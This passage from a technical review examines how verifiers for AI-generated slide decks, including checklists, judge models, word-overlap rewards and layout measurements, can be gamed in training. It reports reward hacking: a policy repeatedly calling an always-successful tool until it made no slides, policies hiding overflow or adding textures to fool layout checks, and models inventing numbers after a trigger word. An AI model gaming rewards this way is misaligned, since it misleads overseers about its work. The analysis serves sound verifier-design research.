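The judge also needs something to check each claim against. *VisAudit* (2026) tests whether models can find a flaw planted in a chart, given a correct data table and a correct written summary. Judge models first screen the flaws, counting one as fair only if someone could notice it by consulting the table and summary. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but a policy in training can make mistakes that its judge has no way to notice. If a deck includes a chart of competitors' costs and the judge has no data on those costs, rewording the criterion won't help the judge find errors in the chart.

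Specific lists are still useful here because they help the judge find violations. Zhang and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to find design flaws without telling it their categories, which is close to applying the universal criterion "contains no design flaws". GPT-4o scored 0.476 with this prompt, 0.584 when the prompt named the main headings, and 0.655 when it defined all 19 categories.

Part of that gain may come from the scoring method, because another model had to translate GPT-4o's free-form answers into the categories. A second test didn't depend on this translation. GPT-4o wrote plans for repairing 50 slides, and three design students who didn't know the categories assessed the flaws behind each step. They judged 59.0% of the flaws accurate when GPT-4o had used the full list, against 28.9% when it hadn't. A universal criterion formally covers faults that nobody thought to list, but these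 are probably the faults a judge is most likely to miss.

### Criteria that appear during grading

University teachers had the same problem long before anyone trained models on rubrics. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes teachers who give students a list of criteria and then discover, while grading, that a criterion missing from the list is crucial to the quality of a piece of work. He calls such a criterion "emergent". Published lists for written work usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he had once gathered more than 50 from such lists, and even that collection was incomplete. Any list short enough to use will therefore leave out important features of some pieces of work.

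Sadler doesn't think that longer lists solve this. Experienced graders recognise some qualities that they can't put into words. Criteria also interact, and even six criteria form 15 pairs. In the plant deck, a chart whose axis starts at 90% and the headline "Demand has fallen sharply" might each be acceptable alone, but together they could make a modest decline look like a collapse. A judge who assessed each separately would miss the problem.

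He proposes a demanding test of whether a list covers enough. Nobody should be able to find or create outstanding work that is less than excellent on any criterion, or poor work that does well on all of them. The original rubric for the plant closure fails the second part because Deck B got full marks on it.

His evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he gives no figures for how often emergent criteria appear. He also acknowledges that grading without a list has serious problems, since graders tire, and a run of excellent essays can make the next one look worse than it is. One difficulty he describes matters less for models. A teacher who adds a criterion halfway through breaks an implicit contract to grade students on the published list. A verifier's author has no such obligation to a policy and can revise the list at any time.

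In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people changed their criteria as they graded. Nine professionals who work with language models wrote criteria for a simple task, usually extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets, and then graded a model's outputs. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. One participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when unsure whether the model should be allowed to extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike".

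The researchers call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. Participants who looked at some examples first still refined their criteria as they graded more. Extracting names is also a much narrower task than making a slide deck, which would probably produce more unexpected mistakes.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. Their study is too small and short to establish such a general claim, with nine people in sessions of little more than an hour, and the participants' criteria might have settled if they had continued. The researchers doubt that they would have, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, and a different model would produce different outputs. The changes weren't necessarily improvements, either. Two participants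 began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs they decided it was enough for most items to be. They may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards.

### Mistakes that appear during training

The model's outputs stayed the same while these participants graded, but during training a policy moves towards whatever its verifier overrates. An author can study a few hundred decks beforehand and write criteria that penalize their most common mistakes, but those decks won't contain the mistakes that first appear during training.

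Training in effect automates the second part of Sadler's test by searching for outputs that do well on every criterion, whether or not they are good. Huang and colleagues' policy received credit for outputting a single "{", and nobody reading a model's early attempts at mathematics would have thought to write a criterion against that. Other policies have learned to praise their own answers.

Which mistakes are common therefore depends on which version of the policy made the decks. The author can sample more decks before training and estimate how many kinds of mistake remain unseen, but the estimate will apply only to the version sampled.

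## What do existing verifiers for slide decks check?

Researchers have built verifiers for slide decks despite these limits, and these check very different things. One has a judge answer dozens of yes-or-no questions about each deck, another has a model guess the brief from the finished deck, and another measures the layout of each slide without a judge.

### PresentBench: a checklist for every task

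*PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 238 slide-making tasks. Each task includes source documents, such as research papers, textbook chapters or earnings reports, averaging 34 pages, and a brief narrow enough that a checklist can fairly require specific content. The published example requires 21 to 35 slides for a computer science lecture, with ten sections in a fixed order, and lists the points each section must cover.

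The researchers wrote a separate checklist for each task, with 54.1 items on average. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, considers each item in a separate call, and a deck that only partly meets an item gets a "no". The items fall into five dimensions:

- Fundamentals (13.0 items on average), such as logical flow, clear titles and correct spelling.
- Visual design and layout (17.0), such as readable fonts and labelled charts.
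- Completeness (12.6): whether the deck contains the points that the brief requires.
- Correctness (11.5): whether those points match the sources. A missing point counts as an error here too.
- Fidelity (one item per slide, on top of the 54.1): whether everything on the slide comes from the sources.

The score is the share of items met in each dimension, averaged over the five:

score = (fundamentals + visual + completeness + correctness + fidelity) / 5

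Items have no weights, so how much an item counts depends only on how many other items share its dimension. In a ten-slide deck, an invented claim on one slide lowers the score by 2 points out of 100. A deck with no charts, diagrams or tables automatically fails three of the 17 visual items in the published example, which lowers its score by 3.5 points. So Deck B would lose fewer points for its invented demand forecast than a sound deck would lose for having no visuals, unless the brief had asked for a forecast.

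The fidelity check is a universal criterion, applied one slide at a time. The judge must trace every statement, number and chart element on the slide to the sources, and the slide fails if any detail is unsupported. Calculations that follow from the sources are allowed, as are figures labeled as illustrations.

Checking slide by slide reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes on a deck's score. If the judge again wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, a slide with six sound claims passes 89% of the time, so a deck of ten such slides would get most of its fidelity marks instead of usually failing outright. A vaguer deck with one claim per slide would still score higher, because each slide would pass 98% of the time.

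The benchmark's results fit this pattern. Of the eight slide-making systems that Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen's had the lowest completeness score, 29.7 out of 100. But its fidelity score, 44.6, was almost the same as the 45.1 scored by Google's NotebookLM, the best system overall.

Completeness and correctness counteract the incentive to say less, but only for points that the brief requires. Any other point earns no credit under the three content dimensions and may make its slide fail the fidelity check. For example, a slide that proposed selling the plant to its managers would fail if the sources never mentioned such a sale, however good the idea was.

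### How well do the scores match people's preferences?

Chen and colleagues compared their checklist with PPTEval, an older method that Zheng, Guan and colleagues developed in *PPTAgent* (2025) to test their own slide-making system. In PPTEval, GPT-4o scores a deck from 1 to 5 on content, design and coherence, using the same criteria for every deck. For content, for example, it checks whether the text is concise and grammatical and the images are relevant. The criteria don't require comparing the deck with its source documents.

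People ranked the decks that five systems made for 24 of the PresentBench tasks. Chen and colleagues compared each method's rankings with the human rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Source of the ranking | Average correlation with people's rankings |
|---|---|
| Other people | 0.664 |
| PresentBench | 0.532 |
| PPTEval | 0.303 |
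| A judge model asked to rank the five decks | 0.258 |

PresentBench does much better than PPTEval here, but its checks on content contribute little to the result. The correlation is 0.629 with only fundamentals and visual design, and 0.319 with only the three content dimensions. (The paper's row labels swap these two figures, but its tick marks and discussion support this reading.) Removing only fidelity raises the correlation to 0.673, slightly above the agreement between people.

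Chen and colleagues explain that participants typically took about three minutes to rank five decks, which is too little time to check them against 34 pages of sources. This is plausible, so the study shows which decks people like at a glance but not whether the content checks identify better decks. A developer who adjusted the checklist to match these rankings would remove fidelity, the dimension most likely to catch Deck B's forecast.

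### Guessing the brief from the deck

In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a model to make business presentations using 14 tools, including ones for searching the web, writing an outline and editing slides. Their reward is a weighted average of six scores. Successful rendering, content quality and what they call the inverse specification reward make up 20% each. A judge's opinions of the slides' code and appearance make up 15% each, and structural rules make up the remaining 10%.

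For the inverse specification reward, a language model sees only the finished deck and tries to work out the topic, audience, number of slides and key themes in the brief. The score is

reconstruction = 0.40 × topic + 0.25 × audience + 0.15 × slide count + 0.20 × themes

The idea is attractive for an open-ended task because any deck that makes its purpose clear could score well, even one that nobody had foreseen.

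In practice, the score depends mostly on matching words. The topic score is the word overlap between the guessed topic and the real one. The themes score also compares the guessed themes with the topic's words, so 60% of the reconstruction score depends on the topic. A deck could score very well by printing its brief on the first slide. An invented forecast wouldn't lower the score if the model could still guess the brief.

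The content-quality score has a similar weakness:

content quality = 0.35 × topic relevance + 0.25 × factual grounding + 0.20 × uniqueness + 0.20 × narrative flow

Topic relevance measures how many slides mention words from the topic, and factual grounding measures how much the slides overlap with the results of the model's research. Uniqueness is the share of slides that aren't duplicates, and narrative flow measures how much of the outline the deck covers. These checks are much narrower than their names suggest. If the model writes that demand rose when its source reported a fall, the slide could still overlap heavily with the source. The model also writes the outline itself, so a deck could cover all of it and still have poor narrative flow.

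Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on 48 business briefs from 0.544 to 0.724. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.794. Kumar and Arunachalam used the same scoring system for training and evaluation, so these figures can't show whether people would prefer the trained model's decks.

Most of the gain probably came from finishing more decks. The model completed 70.8% of the briefs before training and 95.8% afterwards. Its average rendering scores match those rates, at 0.708 and 0.958, which suggests that unfinished decks scored zero. If they scored zero on everything, the average reward for finished decks was about 0.77 before training and 0.76 after. Learning to finish reliably is useful, but on this estimate the finished decks got no better, even as measured by the reward.

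With longer training, the model lost its ability to make decks. One of its tools, `review_deck`, always returned a success message, so every call earned the 0.01 bonus for a successful action. By step 300, the model no longer completed any briefs, and by step 1,000, it called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and made no slides. The six scores could have marked an empty deck as worthless, but calling `review_deck` was a safer way to earn reward than making slides, which could fail and incur a penalty.

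### Measuring the rendered slides

Judges can be unreliable on layout, so some developers have replaced them with programs that measure each slide after a browser has drawn it. *AeSlides* compared such programs with GPT-5.2 on slides that people had labelled. The program for finding distorted slide proportions had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-5.2 accepted slides that were almost square.

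*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), from Peking University and Alibaba, applies this approach to whole decks. Its reward for a slide is the plain average of five measures, each from 0 to 1, and the reward for a deck is the average over its slides:

- **Aspect ratio:** A slide scores 1 if its proportions are 16:9. Being too tall costs more than being too wide, because it usually means that the content has overflowed. A slide that is 10% too tall scores 0.71, and one that is too wide by the same factor scores 0.86.
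- **Whitespace:** The program finds the share of the slide's central area that contains visible detail. The score is 0 if the share is 20% or less, 1 if it is 70% or more, and rises smoothly in between.
- **Collisions:** Each overlap between elements costs 0.5, as does each element within 8 pixels of the slide's edge, so two faults reduce the score to 0.
- **Balance:** The program compares the area of content on the left and right, and at the top and bottom. It gives more weight to the horizontal comparison.
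- **Font readability:** Text between 14 and 52 pixels high gets full credit. Any text under 12 pixels, apart from footnotes, costs 0.5, and so does each dense block of small text.

These measures cover only a few of SlideAudit's 27 design flaws, and omit colour contrast and stretched pictures. They can also penalise good designs that a presenter might choose on purpose. By these definitions, a photograph that fills the slide would lose marks for touching the edges, and a slide with one large number on a plain background would probably score 0 for whitespace.

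A policy can exploit even simple measurements. In *AeSlides*, the policy learned to add textured backgrounds, which the program counted as content, and to hide overflowing material instead of shortening it. To prevent this, the developers removed background images, blurred fine textures and disabled the code that hid the overflow, all before measuring each slide. They argue that such exploits are easier to diagnose in a program than in a judge model.

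*Building Presentation Intelligence* first trained two Qwen models to imitate decks made by stronger models, then trained them further with the visual rewards. Imitation produced most of the improvement. On PresentBench tasks, the larger model's total over the five measures rose from 3.85 to 4.16 after imitation and to 4.36 after training with the visual rewards. The smaller model's total rose from 3.81 to 4.14 and then to 4.20.

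The paper describes the later gains as consistent across all five measures, but its detailed results include some declines. The larger model's whitespace score fell from 0.89 to 0.87. On the slide tasks in GDPval, the version of the smaller model with the highest PresentBench total had an aspect-ratio score of 0.58, down from 0.70.

People preferred the decks made after training with the visual rewards. Three outside annotators compared decks from before and after this training in 150 cases per model, without knowing which was which. They chose the later deck for visual quality 77.1% of the time for the smaller model and 82.4% for the larger one, and for overall quality 66.9% and 71.8% of the time. This is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the reward, because the annotators could have disliked decks that scored well.

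The evidence about content is weaker because the visual rewards don't measure it and the annotators' instructions didn't require them to check the decks against their sources. An appendix is supposed to give PresentBench scores for the models after this stage, but its tables cover only the imitation stage, so the effect on accuracy and completeness is unknown.

Comparing decks in pairs also can't reveal whether a model has started making all its decks alike. When *AeSlides* removed a penalty for moving the model far from its starting point, the reward rose from 3.35 to 3.89, but the model stopped using most of its designs and relied on a few conservative templates. *Building Presentation Intelligence* trained its highest-scoring version of the larger model without this penalty.

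### An invented deck that argues nothing

Suppose a fourth deck about the plant closure, Deck D, has ten tidy slides. Each has "plant closure" in its title and lists a few true but unimportant facts from the sources, such as the year the plant opened. The title slide repeats the topic and names the board as the audience. The deck doesn't state the cost of closure, make a recommendation or give reasons for or against closing the plant.

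None of the papers on these designs tested a deck like Deck D, so its scores below are estimates from the published formulas. *UniPPTBench* (2026) tested whether scores change when finished decks are damaged, but it damaged facts, charts and source coverage rather than the argument.

| Design | Estimated score for Deck D | Reported average for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PresentBench | 50 to 59 out of 100 | 62.5 for NotebookLM, the best system tested |
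| Kumar and Arunachalam's reward | 0.82 to 0.87 out of 1 | 0.794 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Five visual measures | Close to 5 out of 5 | 4.36 for the best trained model |

The estimate for the visual measures is the least likely to be wrong. These measures depend on the size and position of what is on the slide, so a deck with a good layout scores well regardless of what its text says.

Deck D would score an estimated 0.87 on Kumar and Arunachalam's reward. This assumes that it gets full marks for structure and rendering, Claude Opus 4.6's average marks for appearance, and half marks for overlap with the research. It also assumes that a model can guess the whole brief from the title slide. If the model failed to guess the audience, the score would be 0.82. Both scores are higher than that of the average deck by Claude Opus 4.6, and training would favour Deck D over many decks with substantive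 content.

Suppose Deck D meets 10 of 13 PresentBench items on fundamentals, 16 of 17 on visual design, 2 of 12 on completeness and 1 of 11 on correctness. If all ten slides pass the fidelity check, the deck scores 59. If 54% pass, the best average any tested system achieved, it scores 50. Of the three designs, only PresentBench detects how much is missing, because its brief and checklist specify what the deck should contain.

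Even so, Deck D would rank around the middle of the eight systems, because averaging the five dimensions lets good looks and harmless facts make up for missing content. A developer using PresentBench as a reward could avoid this by giving credit for appearance only to decks that meet a minimum standard of completeness, much as Jin and colleagues gave almost no credit to web applications that wouldn't run.

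None of these designs directly checks whether the evidence in a deck supports its recommendation. The table below compares what they check, and also includes PPTEval. Each PresentBench task has its own checklist, so the details for PresentBench come partly from its published example.

| Quality | PresentBench | PPTEval | Kumar and Arunachalam's reward | Five visual measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
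| Layout | About 17 yes-or-no items | Design score from 1 to 5 | Structural rules and a judge's scores for code and appearance | Measured by a program on every slide |
| Coverage of sources | Points that the brief requires | Not checked | Word overlap with research results | Not checked |
| Factual accuracy | Required points and every slide checked against the sources | Not checked | Word overlap only | Not checked |
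| Argument | A general item on logical flow, plus any reasoning that the brief requires | Coherence score for how the structure develops | Coverage of the model's own outline | Not checked |
| Fit to audience | A general item on suitability | No separate criterion | Whether a model can guess the audience | Minimum text size only |

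## How do a verifier's errors change what a model learns?

Verifiers for slide decks leave out some qualities and misjudge others, and how much this harms a model depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is good or bad. The chance of a systematic error also depends on something else about the task or the output, such as its format or a particular word. A judge that misreads one deck in ten, whatever the deck contains, makes random errors. A rubric with no criterion against invented figures makes a systematic error, because it overlooks them in every deck.

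### Random errors weaken the reward

Suppose a verifier gives each output either 1 or 0. It accepts a share *a* of the bad outputs (the false-acceptance rate) and rejects a share *b* of the good ones (the false-rejection rate). If its errors are random, then

average reward of a good output = 1 − b

average reward of a bad output = a

difference = 1 − a − b

With a perfect verifier, the difference in average reward between good and bad outputs is 1. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, good outputs earn 0.8 on average and bad ones earn 0.1, so the difference is 0.7. Training still favours good outputs, but more weakly, so the model learns more slowly. If a and b add up to 1, the reward carries no information about quality, and if they add up to more than 1, training favours bad outputs. The formula is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean reward. Gupta and Joshi note that dividing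 by the standard deviation adds another factor.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much random error training can tolerate. They work at Handshake AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share that the model's code passes, much like a rubric with three equal criteria. An answer without a properly marked block of code gets −0.25. Because a computer can run the tests, the researchers could add errors during training and still measure the model's true performance.

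In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes reversed all the test results for a problem's 16 rollouts, deciding at random each time the problem came up. Before training, the model scored 0.487. The table shows its average score in two evaluations late in training.

| Chance of reversal | 1 − a − b | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
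| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

The losses are small up to 30%, although some are smaller than their uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. The model's best score was 0.892 with both rates at 5% and 0.781 with both at 50%. The score at 50% is surprising because 1 − a − b is then zero, so the test results should provide no useful training signal on average. However, the researchers did not add errors to the −0.25 penalty. The untrained model often ran out of space before it produced any code, and the penalty favored responses that finished. The researchers' records don't show how much of the gain came from finishing and how much from better code.

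The 0.781 is also weak in itself because it is the best score during training and comes from two runs with the same random seed. In the main experiment, four runs with a 50% chance of reversal reached an average best score of only 0.599. The separate rates also can't show whether false acceptance is worse than false rejection. When only one kind of error occurred, it gave all the rollouts the same test score, either 0 or 1, so both kinds erased the comparison between rollouts in the same way.

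Errors on individual rollouts seem to do more harm than errors on whole groups. When the researchers reversed 10% of rollouts one at a time, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups, though only two runs support the first figure. Reversing whole groups leaves 90% of them intact, but if each rollout has a separate 10% chance of reversal, only about 19% of groups of 16 have no errors. A judge that grades decks one by one is more likely to make errors on individual rollouts.

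The formula doesn't fully predict the results of other experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, where the formula predicts slower learning. Another study compared two verifiers that both had a difference of 0.3. The model trained with the verifier that made more false acceptances scored 14.6, and the model trained with the one that made more false rejections scored 16.0. Training without verifier errors produced a score of 20.8.

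### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, arithmetic can restore the average rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes this correction:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, an accepted output gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Good outputs then average exactly 1 and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But when a and b add up to nearly 1, the formula divides by a tiny number and magnifies every chance error.

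A second version needs only the false-rejection rate, b. It multiplies the update for each accepted output by b and the update for each rejected output by b − 1, which is negative. These multipliers average zero for good outputs, so training works by making bad outputs less likely. A small language model estimates b by rechecking a random sample of the answers that the verifier rejected. The paper reports that both versions beat uncorrected training in mathematics and came close to training with correct rewards.

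If a developer applied the first correction before calculating advantages, GRPO would cancel it, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any uniform shift or rescaling of the rewards. The method therefore uses the corrected values directly in the update. Egashira and colleagues describe its effect as essentially a change in how fast the model learns.

Neither version of the correction can fix the plant-closure rubric. Both treat all accepted outputs alike, so if the verifier always accepts an invented forecast, that forecast benefits from the correction as much as sound work does. The paper acknowledges that errors that depend on an output's content violate its assumptions, and it claims only to correct for their average rate.

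### Models can improve with meaningless rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to conclude that a verifier is good enough just because the model improves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards and measured its improvement on a set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
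|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all answers at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward, unrelated to the answers, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from the correct reward. It often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the Qwen model already often reasoned by writing Python code, even though it couldn't run it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%, even with meaningless rewards. Shao and colleagues did not settle on a mechanism at first, but in a revised version of the paper they attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the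 model. They argue that under random rewards this limit favours behaviour that was already common.

Other papers explain such gains differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had seen test problems in earlier training, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that trained models should at least outperform the original models with better prompts, which require no training.

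Under any of these explanations, a rising score is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. A more convincing test would compare the verifier with a random reward and with a reward for merely finishing the task, in more than one model family. Most of the gain that Kumar and Arunachalam reported for slide decks probably came from finishing more decks, so a reward for any complete deck might have produced a similar gain.

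### How a rare mistake becomes common

Training can also make a systematic error more frequent. Suppose that 20% of a policy's outputs are good and earn an average reward of 0.7, because the verifier rejects 30% of them at random. Another 0.1% share a bad form that always earns 1.0. The remaining outputs are bad in other ways and earn 0.

This verifier's false acceptances all go to one form of bad output, which therefore earns more reward than good outputs do. The verifier still looks good on average, since it accepts only 0.125% of all bad outputs, so 1 − a − b is about 0.70. If the false acceptances were spread at random over the bad outputs, each kind of bad output would earn almost nothing, and good outputs would earn far more.

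In an idealised model of training, the probability of each kind of output grows in proportion to exp(reward × t), after which all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Here t measures the total pressure that training has applied, not a number of steps. The ratio of the bad form to the good outputs starts at 1 to 200 and grows as

exp((1.0 − 0.7) × t) = exp(0.3t)

The bad form overtakes when exp(0.3t) reaches 200, which happens at t = ln(200) / 0.3, or about 18.

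| t | Good outputs | Bad form | Other bad outputs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 2.0% | 10.6% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 90.6% | 9.1% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| 18 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 0.86 |
| 30 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.99 |

Training works well at first, and at t = 10 more than nine in ten outputs are good. After that, the average reward keeps rising, but the good outputs almost disappear.

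The same formula describes the best possible policy when training maximises reward minus a standard penalty for moving away from the original model. In that case, t is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty, so a strong enough penalty keeps the bad form rare. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because learning to produce one output also changes the chances of similar ones, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of learning. The policy also has to produce the bad form before the verifier can reward it. If 0.1% of outputs have the bad form, a step of 512 rollouts, the size DeepSeek used, has about a 40% chance of containing at least one example.

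Making the bad form rarer has a limited effect. If it began at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, it would still overtake the good outputs at a t of about 25. Reducing false rejection helps more. If good outputs earned 0.95 instead of 0.7, the bad form wouldn't overtake them until t reached about 106. If the verifier accepted the bad form only half the time, the bad form would earn 0.5 on average and never overtake the good outputs.

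### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues produced several of these outcomes in experiments with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a correct verifier, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two models against each version.

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or false rejections | Slower learning, usually with a similar final score |
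| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning while the model drops the mark |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Improvement stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Performance falls to almost zero |

When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rollouts then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from.

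The two trigger words had different effects because the model learned a different habit from each. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote what looked like code and made up a number as its output. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for training without errors.

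Deck B's invented forecast resembles the "python" case, because making up a number replaces the work of finding one. Deck D's title slide, which has the brief printed on it, is closer to the "Certainly" case. A good deck can also include the brief, but including it earns credit whether or not the rest of the deck is good.

Egashira and colleagues found that the damage from a verifier's errors depended on how common the trigger for a false acceptance was at first and how much extra reward it brought. A word that earned credit only half the time didn't come to dominate the model's answers. The error rate at the start of training mattered less and didn't predict the damage. A model could collapse even when the verifier initially made very few false acceptances. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted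 them on both sides made more errors but only stalled the model's improvement.

These were simple sums with errors the researchers planted, so they show that this can happen but not how often. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead studies false acceptances by an existing set of programming tests. In the results that Gupta and Joshi summarise for such tests, training inflated the reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20. A gap in a verifier can therefore inflate a model's score without making the model noticeably worse.

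### What happens to qualities that the verifier omits?

A quality the verifier omits can get worse even if no trick or trigger word is involved. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimiser whose objective includes only some of the attributes a person values. The person would like more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one reduces another.

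Their first theorem is that if an optimiser settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and score better, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site begins with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimiser ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. That total, about 14.1, is lower than at the start,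 although the site may pass through the best state on the way.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving too far in any direction must eventually produce a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If both conditions hold, any optimiser that pursues an incomplete objective for long enough will push the person's welfare below any chosen level.

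Slide decks fit some of these assumptions better than others. Ten slides have limited space, and a model that puts its effort into layout has less left for checking figures. A deck can also be inaccurate enough to be worse than no deck. But a weak model may improve at several qualities together, because it hasn't reached the point where improving one means sacrificing another. Developers also eventually stop training. And the theorems assume an objective that always rewards more of what it mentions, whereas a rubric of yes-or-no criteria has a maximum score. Once a deck meets every criterion, the policy gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy further. The theorems explain why omitted qualities are at risk, but they don't show that every incomplete rubric will ruin a model.

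Naming every attribute isn't a complete defence either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that cares about every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which its objective can still lead to catastrophe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to stop the optimiser from changing the attributes that the objective omits, which is hard if nobody knows what they are. Penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point is a crude way to attempt this. The second is to keep revising the objective so that it includes whichever attributes currently matter most. They prove that the second remedy works if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the revisions to keep up.

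Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a result that applies to rubrics directly. Most of them work at Scale AI, and they use the result to motivate a method of adding criteria during training. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and that the rubric contains some of these criteria with the right weights. They then compare the average update that training makes with the one it would make if the rubric were complete:

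size of the error in the update ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria

S measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to small changes in its parameters. (Formally, it is the square root of the expected squared length of the gradient of the log-probability.) Penalty weights count as positive numbers. The proof works because the missing criteria can change an output's reward by at most their total weight.

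According to this result, adding a missing criterion with a weight of 5 lowers the maximum error five times as much as adding one with a weight of 1. The actual error can be much smaller. If every rollout meets a missing criterion, leaving it out does no harm, because it would have raised all their rewards equally. Nobody can calculate the maximum in practice, since that would require knowing the weights of criteria that nobody has thought of. The result also assumes a weighted sum, so it doesn't account for the interactions between criteria that worried Sadler.

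The result covers only a single update. Over many updates, random errors tend to cancel out, but a missing criterion can push the policy in the same direction each time, so small errors can add up to a large change in the model.

### Repairing the plant-closure rubric

Giving the criterion against invented figures a weight of 4 stopped the plant-closure rubric from favouring Deck B but left Deck C with zero advantage. Raising the weight to 5 gives Deck C a small positive advantage.

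The rubric can award 5 points to decks without invented figures and divide by the new total of 15. Or it can give "contains invented figures" a weight of −5 and keep dividing by the 10 positive points, which is how Rezaei and colleagues handle penalties.

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Score with 5 points for no invented figures | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
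| Score with a 5-point penalty for invented figures | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Original advantage | −0.27 | +1.34 | −1.07 |
| Advantage with either change | +1.07 | −1.34 | +0.27 |

The two versions produce different scores but identical advantages, because GRPO removes differences in scale. With either version, training now discourages decks like B and encourages the two sound ones, which is the reverse of the original effect.

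Deck A beats Deck B only if the criterion's weight is more than 2, and Deck C beats Deck B only if the weight is more than 3. Deck C has a positive advantage only if the weight is more than 4. An author who noticed the problem but gave the criterion a weight of 1 would still train the model to invent figures.

All of this assumes the judge is always right. The fallible judge in the earlier example passed only 30% of decks with 60 sound claims, and 6% of decks in which one of the 60 was invented. For that judge, a is 0.06, b is 0.70, and 1 − a − b is 0.24. The criterion's average effective weight is therefore 5 × 0.24, or 1.2, less than the 2 Deck A needs to beat Deck B. If all three decks contain 60 claims, the repaired rubric still ranks Deck B first on average.

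The author could raise the weight to 9, which would be just enough to put Deck A ahead. But the judge's random errors would then affect every deck's score more. Improving the judge, or checking each slide separately as PresentBench does, would be better.

### What false rejection costs

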